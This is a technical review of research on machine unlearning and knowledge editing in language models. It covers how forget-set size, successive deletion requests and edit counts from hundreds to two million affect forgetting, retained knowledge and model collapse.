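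For sets larger than 10%, Zhang and colleagues kept using the questions from the 10% set, so the pass mark did not change. With the usual weight, NPO passed at 30% and failed at 50%, which is therefore better evidence of a decline. The p-value at 50% was about 0.001, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.16. With 40 questions, the same distance would have given a p-value of about 0.7.

The timing of the measurements may also have made gradient ascent look worse. At 1%, Zhang and colleagues tested the model after every update, and gradient ascent's forgetting score peaked at the sixth update and then fell sharply. At 5% and 10%, they tested only once per epoch, or about every 6 and 12 updates, and could have missed a short peak. They also compared each method at the epoch with its best forgetting score, which a developer couldn't identify without a retrained model.

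### A method that forgets more from larger sets

*OBLIVIATE* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2025), a later method, produced the opposite trend on TOFU. It uses GPT-4o to pick out revealing words in the forget set, such as names and places, and trains the model to give them zero probability. Two further losses protect fluency and general knowledge. The retrained model's scores are in brackets.

| Share removed | p-value | Model utility | Fluency, from 1 to 5 |
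|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000003 | 64.1 (62.5) | 3.72 (3.53) |
| 5% | 0.004 | 62.8 (61.8) | 3.61 (3.60) |
| 10% | 0.94 | 62.4 (62.4) | 3.08 (3.63) |

The stricter pass mark can't explain this improvement, because it makes the test harder to pass. Assuming the test used the standard numbers of questions, the distance from the retrained model fell from about 0.6 at 1% to 0.18 at 5% and 0.04 at 10%. Utility never dropped below that of the retrained model.

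Other measures were less favourable. At 10%, fluency was half a point below the retrained model's. The retrained model's perplexity on the forget set, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the text, was 39. After OBLIVIATE it was about 10^16, and the unlearned model sometimes answered questions about the forgotten authors with a blank, where a model that had never been trained on these authors would guess. The p-value of 0.94 therefore means only that the truth ratios match, since perplexity still clearly distinguishes the two models.

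Xu and colleagues take the trend as a sign that thorough unlearning needs plenty of data, and they acknowledge that their method works poorly on small sets. A simpler explanation is that they used the same settings throughout, so a larger set meant more training. Perplexity on the forget set rose from about 300,000 at 1% to 300 million at 5% and then to 10^16, as we would expect if the model kept moving in one direction for longer. Their figures for competing methods are harder to interpret. The utility of gradient ascent is 61.5 at 1%, 0.08 at 5% and 63.7 at 10%, a sequence that no plausible effect of set size would produce.

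### More text means more updates

Nearly all of these experiments confound the size of the forget set with the number of updates, because researchers usually fix the number of epochs. In the news test, one epoch took about 12 updates for the smallest set and 50 for the largest. On TOFU, ten epochs took about 12 updates for the 1% forget set and 1,125 for the 90% set. Gradient ascent passes its best point after about six updates even when the forget set covers only two authors, so some of the damage blamed on large sets could come from long training.

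Fixing the number of epochs is still defensible, because the model then sees each example equally often whatever the size of the set. With a fixed number of updates, it would see each example in a larger set less often, and a weaker result might only reflect that. The theorem about logistic regression suggests that fixing the epochs is fair. If the forget examples are nearly unrelated, the change in each example's score depends on the number of steps divided by the number of examples, so doubling both leaves each example as forgotten as before.

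TOFU's answers are all short biographical statements in similar English, so an update that makes one less probable also makes the others slightly less probable, along with similar sentences about retained authors. Over many updates, these effects add up in what the examples have in common. More updates would therefore do more damage even at a fixed number of epochs, and a retain loss would counteract this by restoring what the examples have in common. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the retain loss mattered more when they removed a larger share of the data.

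Neither way of setting the training length isolates the effect of size. To isolate it, researchers would have to train at each size for many lengths and with many retain weights, then compare the whole trade-off curves.

### Invented people with faces

Experiments on models that handle images as well as text show why the curve matters. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught two versions of LLaVA-1.5 about 20 invented people, then removed one to four of them (5% to 20%). They first made sure the models had learned the material, because they had found that earlier benchmarks of this kind often tested the removal of facts the model never knew. Before unlearning, the 7-billion-parameter version reproduced 91.5% of the personal details exactly, and the 13-billion-parameter version reproduced 96.4%.

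As the forget set grew, all five unlearning methods removed more of the targeted details, but the models also lost more details about the people they were meant to remember. Kwon and colleagues describe this as a universal trade-off. However, they trained for five epochs at every size, so forgetting one person took about 10 updates and forgetting four took about 40. The extra updates would produce the same pattern even if the trade-off between forgetting and retention were the same at every size.

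Retained knowledge declined less in the larger model. Kwon and colleagues suggest that its spare parameters limit the damage from unlearning. But the larger model also forgot less of the target knowledge, as the scores at 20% show. The scores come from questions that name the person. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain loss added, and NPO is used here without a retain loss.

| Model and method | Forgotten details still reproduced | Retained details reproduced |
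|---|---|---|
| 7B, gradient difference | 28.6% | 74.6% |
| 13B, gradient difference | 40.7% | 78.1% |
| 7B, NPO | 21.8% | 50.5% |
| 13B, NPO | 36.1% | 63.0% |

With gradient difference, the larger model kept 3.5 points more than the smaller model of the details it was meant to retain, but also 12 points more of the details it should have lost. With NPO, it kept 12.5 and 14.3 points more, respectively. The larger model may simply have changed less under the same training. A general test of image understanding gives better evidence of a real advantage. NPO lowered the smaller model's score on that test from 71.3 to 68.7, and the larger model's only from 74.0 to 73.7.

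Kwon and colleagues also ranked each person's true details against the other values in the dataset by the probability the model gave them. A score of 100 means the true value came first. This score rose with the size of the forget set even though the model reproduced fewer details, and they conclude that heavier unlearning often hides knowledge without erasing it. They may be right, but a random ranking would average 50, and the smaller model scored between 52 and 55 with the 20% forget set on questions that named the person. Those scores suggest that it retained little hidden knowledge of this kind.

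### Deleting one person or five

In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) compared deleting one invented person out of 60 with deleting five. They asked directly for the deleted people's attributes, and tested indirectly by asking whose attribute something was, whether two images belonged to the same person, and how people were related. For one method, they report how the results changed on five models for all four kinds of question. The models revealed more about the deleted people after five deletions than after one in 16 of the 20 comparisons, less in two, and the same amount in two. Sun and colleagues conclude that tests on a single person systematically understate what remains after larger deletions.

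The method, MMUN-Lang, changes only selected weights in the language part of the model. Its results on the people the model was supposed to remember make that conclusion less certain. The table gives the share of attributes the models recalled correctly.

| Model | Deleted people, one → five deleted | Retained people, one → five deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 14.3% → 40.0% | 61.9% → 79.5% |
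| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.8% → 44.8% | 68.6% → 93.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.2% → 14.3% | 66.9% → 64.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28.6% → 42.4% | 95.8% → 94.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 69.1% → 42.4% | 98.5% → 94.6% |

In four of the five models, the two columns move in the same direction. After the larger deletion, the two smaller Qwen models scored higher on both the people to be forgotten and the people to be retained, so the method had affected them less overall, even though deleting five people took about five times as many updates. A more varied forget set may leave fewer weights that matter only to that set, which would give the method less to change. Only LLaVA-1.5-7B got worse at both forgetting and retaining, as it would if the trade-off curve had worsened, though its retained score fell by little more than a point.

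On the indirect questions, more recovery doesn't always mean worse unlearning. Before LLaVA-1.5-7B had learned anything about these people, it correctly answered 56% of the relationship questions about the single person and 62% of those about the five. After unlearning, it answered none correctly for one deleted person and 13% for five. Both results are far below the earlier scores, so the rise from 0% to 13% brought the model closer to how it performed before learning about these people. There were only nine such questions per person, so the result for a single deletion depends heavily on who that person was.

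The results for gradient ascent were what we would expect from longer training. In four of the five models with results for both sizes, recall of the deleted people's attributes was lower after five deletions than after one. The largest drop was in Llama 3.2, from 88.1% to 58.1%, where recall for the retained people also fell, from 99.9% to 90.5%.

The indirect questions point to one way removing more could help. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model still knows that the mountain has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, anyone can work out the missing fact. Including the crater in the forget set prevents this, but it also removes knowledge the developer might have wanted to keep. The earlier comparison of forget sets with and without supporting facts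 showed the same trade-off.

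## Unlearning through many successive requests

Deletion requests seldom arrive together, so a developer who eventually removes 10% of a dataset may do so in dozens of small steps, each starting from the model produced by the previous one. Ren and colleagues list such sequences as one obstacle to using unlearning in practice. In the *MUSE* news test, retained performance tended to drop with each of four successive requests, but a single large removal also did serious damage. To tell whether removing data in steps does more harm than removing it all at once, we need to compare the two with the same total amount removed and the same degree of forgetting.

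### Overshooting what is already half forgotten

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison and describes two ways damage can build up. In accumulative decline, each request reduces retained performance somewhat, and the losses add up. In cascading degradation, an early request also makes the model partly forget data that later requests will target. A developer who then applies the usual procedure to that data at the usual strength overshoots.

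Gradient ascent is especially prone to this because it takes its largest steps on what the model has already forgotten. If earlier requests have lowered the probability of an answer from 0.9 to 0.5, the first step to unlearn that answer is five times as large as it would have been at 0.9. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression. When two forget sets are correlated, removing the second after the first changes the model's scores more than removing the second alone would, and the excess grows at least in proportion to the number of steps.

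NPO's shrinking weight w slows unlearning, but whether it does so across requests depends on the reference model. If the reference is the original model, an answer that earlier requests have already made much less probable starts with a low weight. If the developer resets the reference to the current model at every request, the same answer starts with a weight of 1, even though its probability has already fallen.

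Wuerkaixi and colleagues used NPO with a retain loss to remove five groups of TOFU authors one after another. The model's probabilities for the later groups fell substantially before the method had been applied to them. The researchers then removed each group separately from the original model, tuning the learning rate so that forgetting matched on ROUGE, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Successive unlearning reduced retained performance more per request than separate removal did, and the gap widened with each request. They also compared it with joint unlearning, which removes all the groups requested so far at once. At matched forgetting, retained performance declined mildly under joint unlearning as groups were added, but drastically under successive unlearning.

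This is the best evidence that order and repetition themselves cause damage, because the total removed and the measured forgetting were both the same. But TOFU's biographies closely resemble one another, so removing one group is bound to affect the next, which makes the effect easier to find. When the researchers alternated between news articles and Harry Potter books, moving from news to the first book did little damage, but the older methods got much worse at the third request, which returned to news.

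### Does the fifth request cost more than the first?

If requests did not interact, five of the same size should reduce utility roughly five times as much as one. We can check this with the utility scores from Wuerkaixi and colleagues and from *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026). Both studies used TOFU, but each request covered four authors in the earlier study and two in the later one. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that needs no reference model. Every method in the table also trains on retained data or penalizes changed predictions on it.

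| Model and method | Utility lost at the first request | Five times that | Utility lost after five requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, NPO with a retain loss | 0.041 | 0.207 | 0.340 |
| Phi-1.5, NPO with a penalty | 0.051 | 0.254 | 0.245 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, gradient difference | 0.026 | 0.130 | 0.443 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NPO with a retain loss | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.211 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SimNPO with a retain loss | 0.054 | 0.270 | 0.113 |

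Three of the five methods lost much more than the proportional amount, one lost about that much, and SimNPO lost less than half of it. The figures for Phi-1.5 understate the interaction, because Wuerkaixi and colleagues halved the learning rate after every request. The fifth request therefore ran at a sixteenth of the original rate, yet with the retain loss it reduced utility three times as much as the first did.

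Some of the acceleration comes from measuring model utility as a harmonic mean. If one of two scores stays at 0.6 while the second falls from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.2, their harmonic mean drops by 0.12 and then by 0.18, even though the second score fell by 0.2 each time.

### Hundreds of requests

Five requests are few for a deployed model. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used gradient ascent to carry out 100 successive unlearning requests on Llama-3-8B, and accuracy on both the forget and the retain data fell sharply within about 25 requests. Edited models also collapse after long series of edits. But unprotected gradient ascent ruined a model in about 12 updates in the one-off news test, so the Llama result is little evidence about the effect of splitting up a removal.

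Their longer test, which runs to 300 requests on invented personal, copyrighted and harmful texts, is more informative. It measures retention by how closely the model matches a reference model fine-tuned without the forget set, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Retention on Llama-3-8B after | 60 requests | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
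| Gradient difference | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| NPO with a penalty | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

NPO used by itself was the only method that declined throughout. FIT, the researchers' own method, declined up to 120 requests and then held steady for another 180. Gradient difference recovered, presumably because each request included another round of training on retained data. That recovery may not be reliable, since the same method fell from 0.85 to 0.44 on the larger Qwen3-14B.

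For each request, FIT first compares the new text with earlier requests and skips passages that are nearly the same, unless leaving one out noticeably changes the model's loss. It then estimates how strongly the model depends on the remaining text and uses that estimate to choose a harsher or gentler unlearning method. Finally, it blanks out each layer in turn to measure how much that layer matters for the text, and updates only the quarter of layers that matter most.

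Retention after 300 requests fell from 0.71 to 0.63 without the filter, to 0.48 without the choice of layers, and to 0.07 without the choice of method. Repeated text, the cause closest to cascading degradation, mattered least here, and getting the strength right for each request mattered far more, which also fits the idea of overshooting.

The filter is awkward for privacy requests because the developer must keep the earlier requests, or at least numerical summaries of them, to recognize repetition. The developer must also decline to process some of the text that people asked to have removed.

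### A chain of four news requests

Another way to limit the damage is to separate the model's internal representations of the forget set from those of other data. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) adds a contrastive term to the unlearning loss. This term pulls together the representations of two slightly altered versions of each forget example and pushes them away from those of retained examples. The separation is meant to let later updates act on the forget set with less effect on its neighbours.

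They applied SimNPO to four successive requests from the MUSE news archive, with and without this term. Forgetting is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model has moved at least as far from the original as the retrained model did.

| After request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained knowledge, SimNPO | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| Retained knowledge, full-strength term | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |
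| Retained knowledge, term at 0.3 strength | 0.473 | 0.415 | 0.103 | 0.061 |
| Forgetting, SimNPO | 0.556 | 0.807 | 0.801 | 1.000 |
| Forgetting, full-strength term | 0.839 | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.604 |

Between the first and the fourth request, retained knowledge fell by 37.1% with SimNPO and by 3.0% with the full-strength term. These percentages exclude the loss from the first request, which was larger with the term. After the fourth request, the model with the term was 14% below the 0.475 that SimNPO had after the first.

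The term also made forgetting weaker at each request, while SimNPO's forgetting grew stronger. Tang and Khanna combine forgetting and retention in one score, and after four requests the two versions score similarly, at 0.489 with the term and 0.460 without it. Much of the apparent protection could therefore come from forgetting less rather than from a better trade-off between forgetting and retention.

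With the term at 0.3 strength, retained knowledge fell by 87.2%, far more than without the term. This version had looked as good as plain SimNPO after the first request and slightly better after the second, so a developer who tested it on only one or two requests would have had no warning of the collapse. Each chain ran only once, so we don't know how often the collapse would recur.

### Keeping requests out of each other's way

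Belieni and colleagues use a geometric method called Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP) to prevent interference between requests. After each request, COP passes the forget set through the model, records the inputs that reach each layer and stores the main directions in which they lie. When the next request arrives, COP removes the part of each update that acts on those directions. If V holds the stored directions as columns and G is the proposed update, COP applies G(I − VVᵀ) instead. To the extent that an earlier forget example lies within the stored directions, the layer's response to it cannot change, so later requests can neither restore the example nor suppress it further.

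With gradient difference on the 3-billion-parameter Llama, COP reduced the utility lost over five requests from 0.443 to 0.101. The two versions were level after the first request, when there was nothing yet to protect, so the difference arose during the later ones. They also forgot different amounts, with the ROUGE score on the forgotten authors ending at 0.07 without COP and 0.38 with it. The higher score is probably nearer the target, because a larger Llama 2 model retrained without a tenth of TOFU also scored 0.38 in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). COP therefore seems to have kept the model from forgetting too much. However, it left more behind by a stricter measure, the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first, which was 71% with COP and 12% without it.

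For real people the model had learned about in pretraining, the benefit of COP varied by method. SimNPO's final utility was 0.72 with COP and 0.62 without it. NPO's was about 0.60 either way, though COP increased forgetting.

Each request COP handles limits how much the model can change for later ones. Belieni and colleagues tested only five requests, storing up to 256 directions per layer for each. In a layer with 4,096 input dimensions, 16 requests at that limit would use up every direction, and the layer could no longer change. Dividing the same space among 300 requests would leave about 13 directions for each, and anything outside those directions would be unprotected.

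A developer can instead use different weights for different requests. ALKN, a method from Wuerkaixi and colleagues, first fine-tunes a copy of the model to fit the forget set better, then subtracts most of that change from the model. During the fine-tuning, a mask gradually narrows the update to 30% of the weights, favouring those that earlier requests did not use. ALKN also lowers the learning rate on weights that earlier requests used, and sets a weaker training target for text that the model has already partly forgotten.

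On Phi-1.5, utility fell from 0.524 to 0.453 over five requests with ALKN, while with NPO plus a retain loss it ended at 0.184. But if each request's mask covers 30% of the weights, only three masks fit without overlapping. Belieni and colleagues also object that every input passes through the whole network, so using separate weights for each request doesn't guarantee that the effects stay separate. In their test on a small Llama model, ALKN's utility fell from 0.599 to 0.004, even though they tried 12 settings. Xu and colleagues measured a retention of 0.62 for ALKN after 300 requests. Each group found its own method best overall, and ALKN's results evidently depend heavily on the model and the settings.

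The separation is complete in O³, an older method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on module for all deletions. A detector sets how strongly the module applies to each question. In the TOFU test on the 3-billion-parameter model, O³ preserved nearly all utility, but the model's top prediction was still correct for 91% of the tokens in the answers it was meant to forget. Anyone with the weights can also remove the module, so O³ is unsuitable for a model that a developer plans to publish.

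### Starting again with the whole list

The simplest way to avoid interference is to go back to the original model at each request and remove everything requested so far. Wuerkaixi and colleagues call this unrealistic. The developer has to keep the original model and all the data that people wanted deleted. The work also grows quickly, since 100 requests of equal size would require processing the equivalent of 5,050. Handling requests in batches reduces the work but leaves the data in the model until each batch is processed.

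A method with a fixed stopping point might make such repetition less necessary. Lu and colleagues' method, DareU, trains a classifier to predict whose data an answer came from, then uses reinforcement learning to steer the model away from answers the classifier traces to the people being forgotten. Training aims for a score of zero on every example, so it should put little further pressure on an answer that an earlier request has already made untraceable. In a single removal of a tenth of TOFU from Llama 2, DareU's ROUGE score on the forgotten authors was 0.41, close to the retrained model's 0.38, but its score on the retained authors was 0.80, compared with 0.92 for the retrained model.

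DareU took 471 seconds for that removal, and retraining took 1,224. Three removals of that size would take about 1,413 seconds, longer than waiting for all three requests and retraining once. This is true only because retraining here means repeating a short round of fine-tuning. Retraining to remove knowledge learned in pretraining would take far longer.

### How much of the damage comes from repetition

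The share of damage due to repetition varies too much between methods to give a single figure. With gradient difference on the 3-billion-parameter Llama, about 70% of the lost utility was in excess of five times the loss from the first request, and COP removed slightly more than that excess. With SimNPO on the same model, there was no excess. Repetition probably accounts for most of the damage when requests resemble one another and the method keeps acting on text the model has already unlearned. In those cases, the damage from a long sequence is a poor guide to the damage from removing the same amount at once. But joint removal also became somewhat more damaging as Wuerkaixi and colleagues added requests, so avoiding repetition reduces the effect of size without eliminating it.

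## Knowledge editing from one fact to a million

The unlearning sequences described so far had at most 300 requests. Knowledge-editing researchers have made up to 2 million edits to a single model, so their experiments cover a far wider range of sizes. But because an edit replaces an answer instead of removing it, these experiments show what many small changes do to a network and are only indirect evidence about pure removal.

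### A layer as a store of keys and values

Most of these methods change feed-forward layers, which process each token of a text separately. Such a layer turns its input into a long vector k, the key, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights W to produce an output v, the value:

v = Wk.

When a model reads "The capital of Malaysia is", the key at the word "Malaysia" identifies the country, and the value supplies facts about it that later layers can use. A developer can change a fact by changing one key's value.

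ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) does this in two steps, which Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, illustrate by moving Malaysia's capital to Singapore. ROME first uses gradient descent to search for a value v* that would make the model answer "Singapore", without changing any weights. It then changes W so that the key k* for Malaysia produces that value:

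W_new = W + (v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The matrix C summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying W_new by k* gives exactly v*. Of all the changes to W that achieve this, the formula gives the one that alters the outputs for ordinary keys least on average.

Some disturbance remains because keys overlap. If C is the identity matrix, a retained key with the same length as k* and a cosine of 0.1 to it receives a tenth of the change that k* does. Over 1,000 such edits, these disturbances add up to about three times the full change from one edit if their directions are unrelated, and 100 times if they all point the same way. So even flawless edits should do more damage as they accumulate.

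MEMIT, ROME's successor, can write many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It doesn't insist on hitting each new value exactly. Instead it minimizes

λ · Σ‖W_new k₀ − Wk₀‖² + Σ‖W_new k* − v*‖²,

where the first sum covers retained keys k₀, the second covers the edits, and λ sets the balance between them.

Researchers usually test editing methods on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to write into a model, or on ZsRE, a set of questions with true answers. Efficacy is the share of edits that succeed, and specificity is the share of other facts that survive. On CounterFact, those other facts are about related subjects, so specificity there measures damage to related knowledge. Many studies count a CounterFact edit as successful if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and a ruined model passes that test about half the time.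 When Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, made more than 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, three methods that had destroyed the model still scored between 49% and 51% on both efficacy and specificity, so the floor for both scores is about 50%.

### Collapse after a few hundred edits

Early results suggested that a model could handle very few edits. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact statements. They used ROME to write the facts, one at a time, into two older models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT2-XL (1.5 billion).

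Nearly all the early edits succeeded, but even these damaged the models' knowledge of related facts, and the models slowly lost earlier edits and language skills. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits, a single edit would leave a model unable to recall earlier edits, accept new ones or perform any of four simple language tasks.

Gupta and colleagues called these "disabling edits". On average, a disabling edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit did. Applying one to a fresh model wrecked that model too, so the accumulation of earlier edits can't explain the collapse. Longer sequences had more chances to include a disabling edit. If one fact in 500 were disabling, a random sequence of 100 edits would have an 18% chance of containing one, and a sequence of 1,000 would have an 86% chance.

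With MEMIT, by contrast, GPT-J collapsed only after about 1,400 edits. The edit that triggered the collapse did no such harm when it was made first, so the earlier edits did matter.

### A mistake in the code

Within the same year, *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced the disabling edits to ROME's published code. To make an edit work in different contexts, ROME averages the key over several versions of the prompt with random text added. The code used this averaged key in some parts of the formula and the key of the bare prompt in others.

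Using two different keys may be so harmful because the denominator can then come close to zero, and dividing by it produces an enormous update. When the same key is used in both places, the denominator is k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, which is always positive. Gupta and colleagues fixed the code by using the averaged key throughout and made 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, both separately and in sequence.

| How the 5,000 edits were made | Efficacy | Success on paraphrases | Specificity |
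|---|---|---|---|
| Each on a fresh model, original code | 99.9% | 96.3% | 75.8% |
| Each on a fresh model, repaired code | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% |
| One after another, original code | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| One after another, repaired code | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |

Fixing the bug behind the sudden collapse brought efficacy in a long sequence almost back to the level of single edits. Specificity barely benefited and still fell by 21 points between single edits and the full sequence. General performance also kept declining gradually, which Gupta and colleagues describe as an inherent limitation of ROME.

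### Weights that feed their own growth

Editing damages a model gradually in part because it enlarges the weights. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues found that 10,000 edits with MEMIT increased the norm (overall size) of the edited matrices in Llama-3-8B to more than 10 times its original value. AlphaEdit, a successor that tries to protect retained knowledge, doubled the norm. Larger weights produce larger outputs, so the edited layers dominate the rest of the network. This helps the model produce each new fact, but it also suppresses information from other layers that the model needs for other tasks.

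The search for v* makes this worse by raising the probability of the new answer too far. Llama-3-8B gave facts it had learned in training an average probability of 0.49, but facts edited in with a batch version of ROME got 0.99. Gupta and colleagues therefore stopped the search as soon as the new answer became the most probable one. After 10,000 edits with AlphaEdit, this raised efficacy from 72.7% to 88.4%, but specificity only from 52.9% to 56.5%. With early stopping and a limit on the norm, they made 10,000 edits without reducing performance on general language tasks.

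Liu, Zhu and colleagues derived how the growth sustains itself. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix, the nth edit changes the squared norm of the weights as follows:

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v*‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k*‖².

The weights grow whenever the new value is longer than the old one. The search for v* starts from the old value and adds a correction, so larger weights lead to longer values, which enlarge the weights further. In the experiments, the growth was close to exponential. If each edit added 0.1% to the squared norm of the weights, that norm would be 2.7 times its original size after 1,000 edits and about 150 times after 5,000.

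Their remedy, a single line of code, rescales each value to the length typical of edits to the original model before writing it into the weights. On Llama-3-8B, this moved the point of collapse from 400 edits to 1,500 for MEMIT and from 4,000 to more than 21,000 for AlphaEdit. Across four editors, the usable range grew more than fourfold on average. Single edits worked about as well as before, so the gain doesn't come from making each edit weaker.

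The researchers then wrote in all but about a thousand of the CounterFact statements, 20,877 in total, one at a time.

| Model | Efficacy | Specificity before editing | Specificity after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 98.0% | 89.8% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.4% | 86.2% | 73.2% |
| GPT-J | 98.7% | 83.7% | 60.8% |

Controlling the norm kept Llama-3-8B from collapsing. Its scores on most general language tasks held steady, though it got noticeably worse at recognizing paraphrases. But editing still damaged its knowledge of related facts, where it lost about three quarters of its margin over the 50% that a ruined model would score.

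### No free directions to write in

AlphaEdit implements the protection described in the theory above by restricting each change to directions orthogonal to every retained key, known as the null space of those keys. This should leave the outputs for those keys unchanged.

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) shows why this fails. The matrix of retained keys typically has full rank, meaning that ordinary text uses every direction at least a little, perhaps because the network represents more features than it has dimensions. The true null space is then empty, so AlphaEdit treats directions with very little use, below a threshold of 0.02, as unused. Each edit therefore slightly disturbs retained knowledge, and these disturbances add up. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit often disturbed retained outputs more than MEMIT did, although MEMIT doesn't guarantee that it will preserve them.

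BetaEdit restores a penalty for disturbing retained keys and keeps new edits away from the keys of earlier ones. Liu, Liu and Li prove that taking earlier edits into account reduces the total change to the weights, provided that edits don't pull in opposite directions. With both parts of BetaEdit, Llama-3-8B survived 10,000 CounterFact edits made one at a time, but it was ruined by 5,000 when either part was removed. The efficacy and specificity scores below come from a stricter test, in which the right answer must be the model's top choice. MMLU is a broad exam of general knowledge.

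| Llama-3-8B after | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| Specificity (about 22% before editing) | 19.0% | 15.1% | 10.2% |
| MMLU | 60.1 | 59.0 | 57.4 |

The exam score fell by less than 3 points between 300 and 10,000 edits, while the model lost about half of its knowledge of related facts. A developer who checked only general benchmarks would have missed most of the damage.

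The effect of editing also depends on whether the new facts are true. On ZsRE, where the edits are mostly true, efficacy was still 96.6% after 10,000 edits, and specificity was slightly higher than in the unedited model. True facts fit with what the model already encodes, so they don't have to override it as false ones do.

Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026), in *LOKI*, instead look for free directions in the null space of the weight matrix itself, and edit within it. This space always exists because these matrices have more inputs than outputs. The method avoids collecting retained keys, which takes about 56 hours on one graphics processor for Llama-3-8B, and they report gains of up to 14% in average accuracy. Their theorem shows that the null space contains every direction the training data left unused, but it may also contain directions the data used. If ordinary text uses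 all directions, none of them is completely safe to edit.

### Two million edits

The largest experiments, in *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), skip the search for a new value. For each fact, they record the layer's input and the gradient, which shows how the layer's output should change to make the right answer more probable. They then adjust these numbers using the mean and spread over all edits so far. A least-squares formula combines each batch of 100 edits into one change to the weights.

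The adjustment, now known as lifelong normalization, allows the method to run for so long. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The gradients of different edits share a common component, so unadjusted updates would keep pushing the weights in the same direction. Subtracting the running mean leaves mostly what is specific to each fact. Under the paper's assumptions, updates for unrelated facts become nearly perpendicular to one another and stay bounded in size. Small updates also change the model slowly, which keeps the running statistics accurate for the next batch.

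In this setting, earlier edits can help later ones. Ma and colleagues tested the second half of a long sequence of edits with and without the first half, and it worked better with it. The benefit comes from better statistics and hardly depends on the subject of the earlier facts. Warming up on medical facts instead of facts from the target dataset changed the scores by only 0.43 points on average.

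Gu and colleagues also built UltraEditBench, a set of more than 2 million facts from the database Wikidata. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B alongside the scores Ma and colleagues report for the unedited model.

| Llama-3-8B | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 27.3% | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| After 20,000 edits | 85.7% | 81.3% | 68.7% |
| After 2 million edits | 83.5% | 79.1% | 78.1% |

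Increasing the number of edits a hundredfold lowered efficacy by about two points. Three other models also scored between 80% and 82% after 2 million edits. Nobody has run the older methods at this scale, partly because they are too slow. At the speeds Ma and colleagues measured, 2 million edits would take UltraEdit about 39 hours and AlphaEdit more than four months.

The earlier limit on exact, independent changes to a layer is a poor guide to how many answers an editor can change. That limit is the number of dimensions in the layer's keys, or 14,336 in Llama-3-8B. Ma and colleagues edit seven layers of that model, which have about 100,000 dimensions in total, but they make about twenty times as many edits. The number of edits can exceed the limit because a model needs only to rank the right answer first, which leaves room for error in the values, and because facts of the same kind can share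 much of their change.

### What the high scores measure

The score on unrelated questions, which is meant to measure whether the model kept what it knew, rose from 27% to 78%. Keeping existing knowledge can't raise a score, so the edits must have taught the model something general. This was most likely the benchmark's answer format, though some edits may also have supplied facts needed to answer other questions. Either effect could hide a real loss of knowledge, and learning the format could also explain part of the success on edited facts. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that scores based on matching tokens may not fully measure whether an edit has worked.

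Gu and colleagues report that efficacy on ZsRE drops from 84.5% to 36.2% without normalization, averaged over three models. This doesn't show that normalization prevents damage, because the unedited models average 36.1% on the same test, and the other two scores match almost as closely. Without normalization, the updates were evidently too small to have any effect. Better evidence comes from a variant in which the researchers stopped updating the running statistics. The models collapsed, with efficacy falling to 1.1% and specificity to 0.1%.

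Most of the 2 million edits also add or reinforce true facts, whereas a developer who wants to remove knowledge must override what the model has learned. The evidence on overriding is mixed. On FEVER, a set of claims to which editors assign "true" or "false" at random, UltraEdit reached 97% efficacy after 100,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, where guessing would give about 50%. But on CounterFact, Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured only 60% efficacy for UltraEdit after 20,877 edits, barely above the floor, and 44% specificity. They made one edit per step instead of 100, which gives the method much less to average over, so the false facts may not be the only reason for the low scores.

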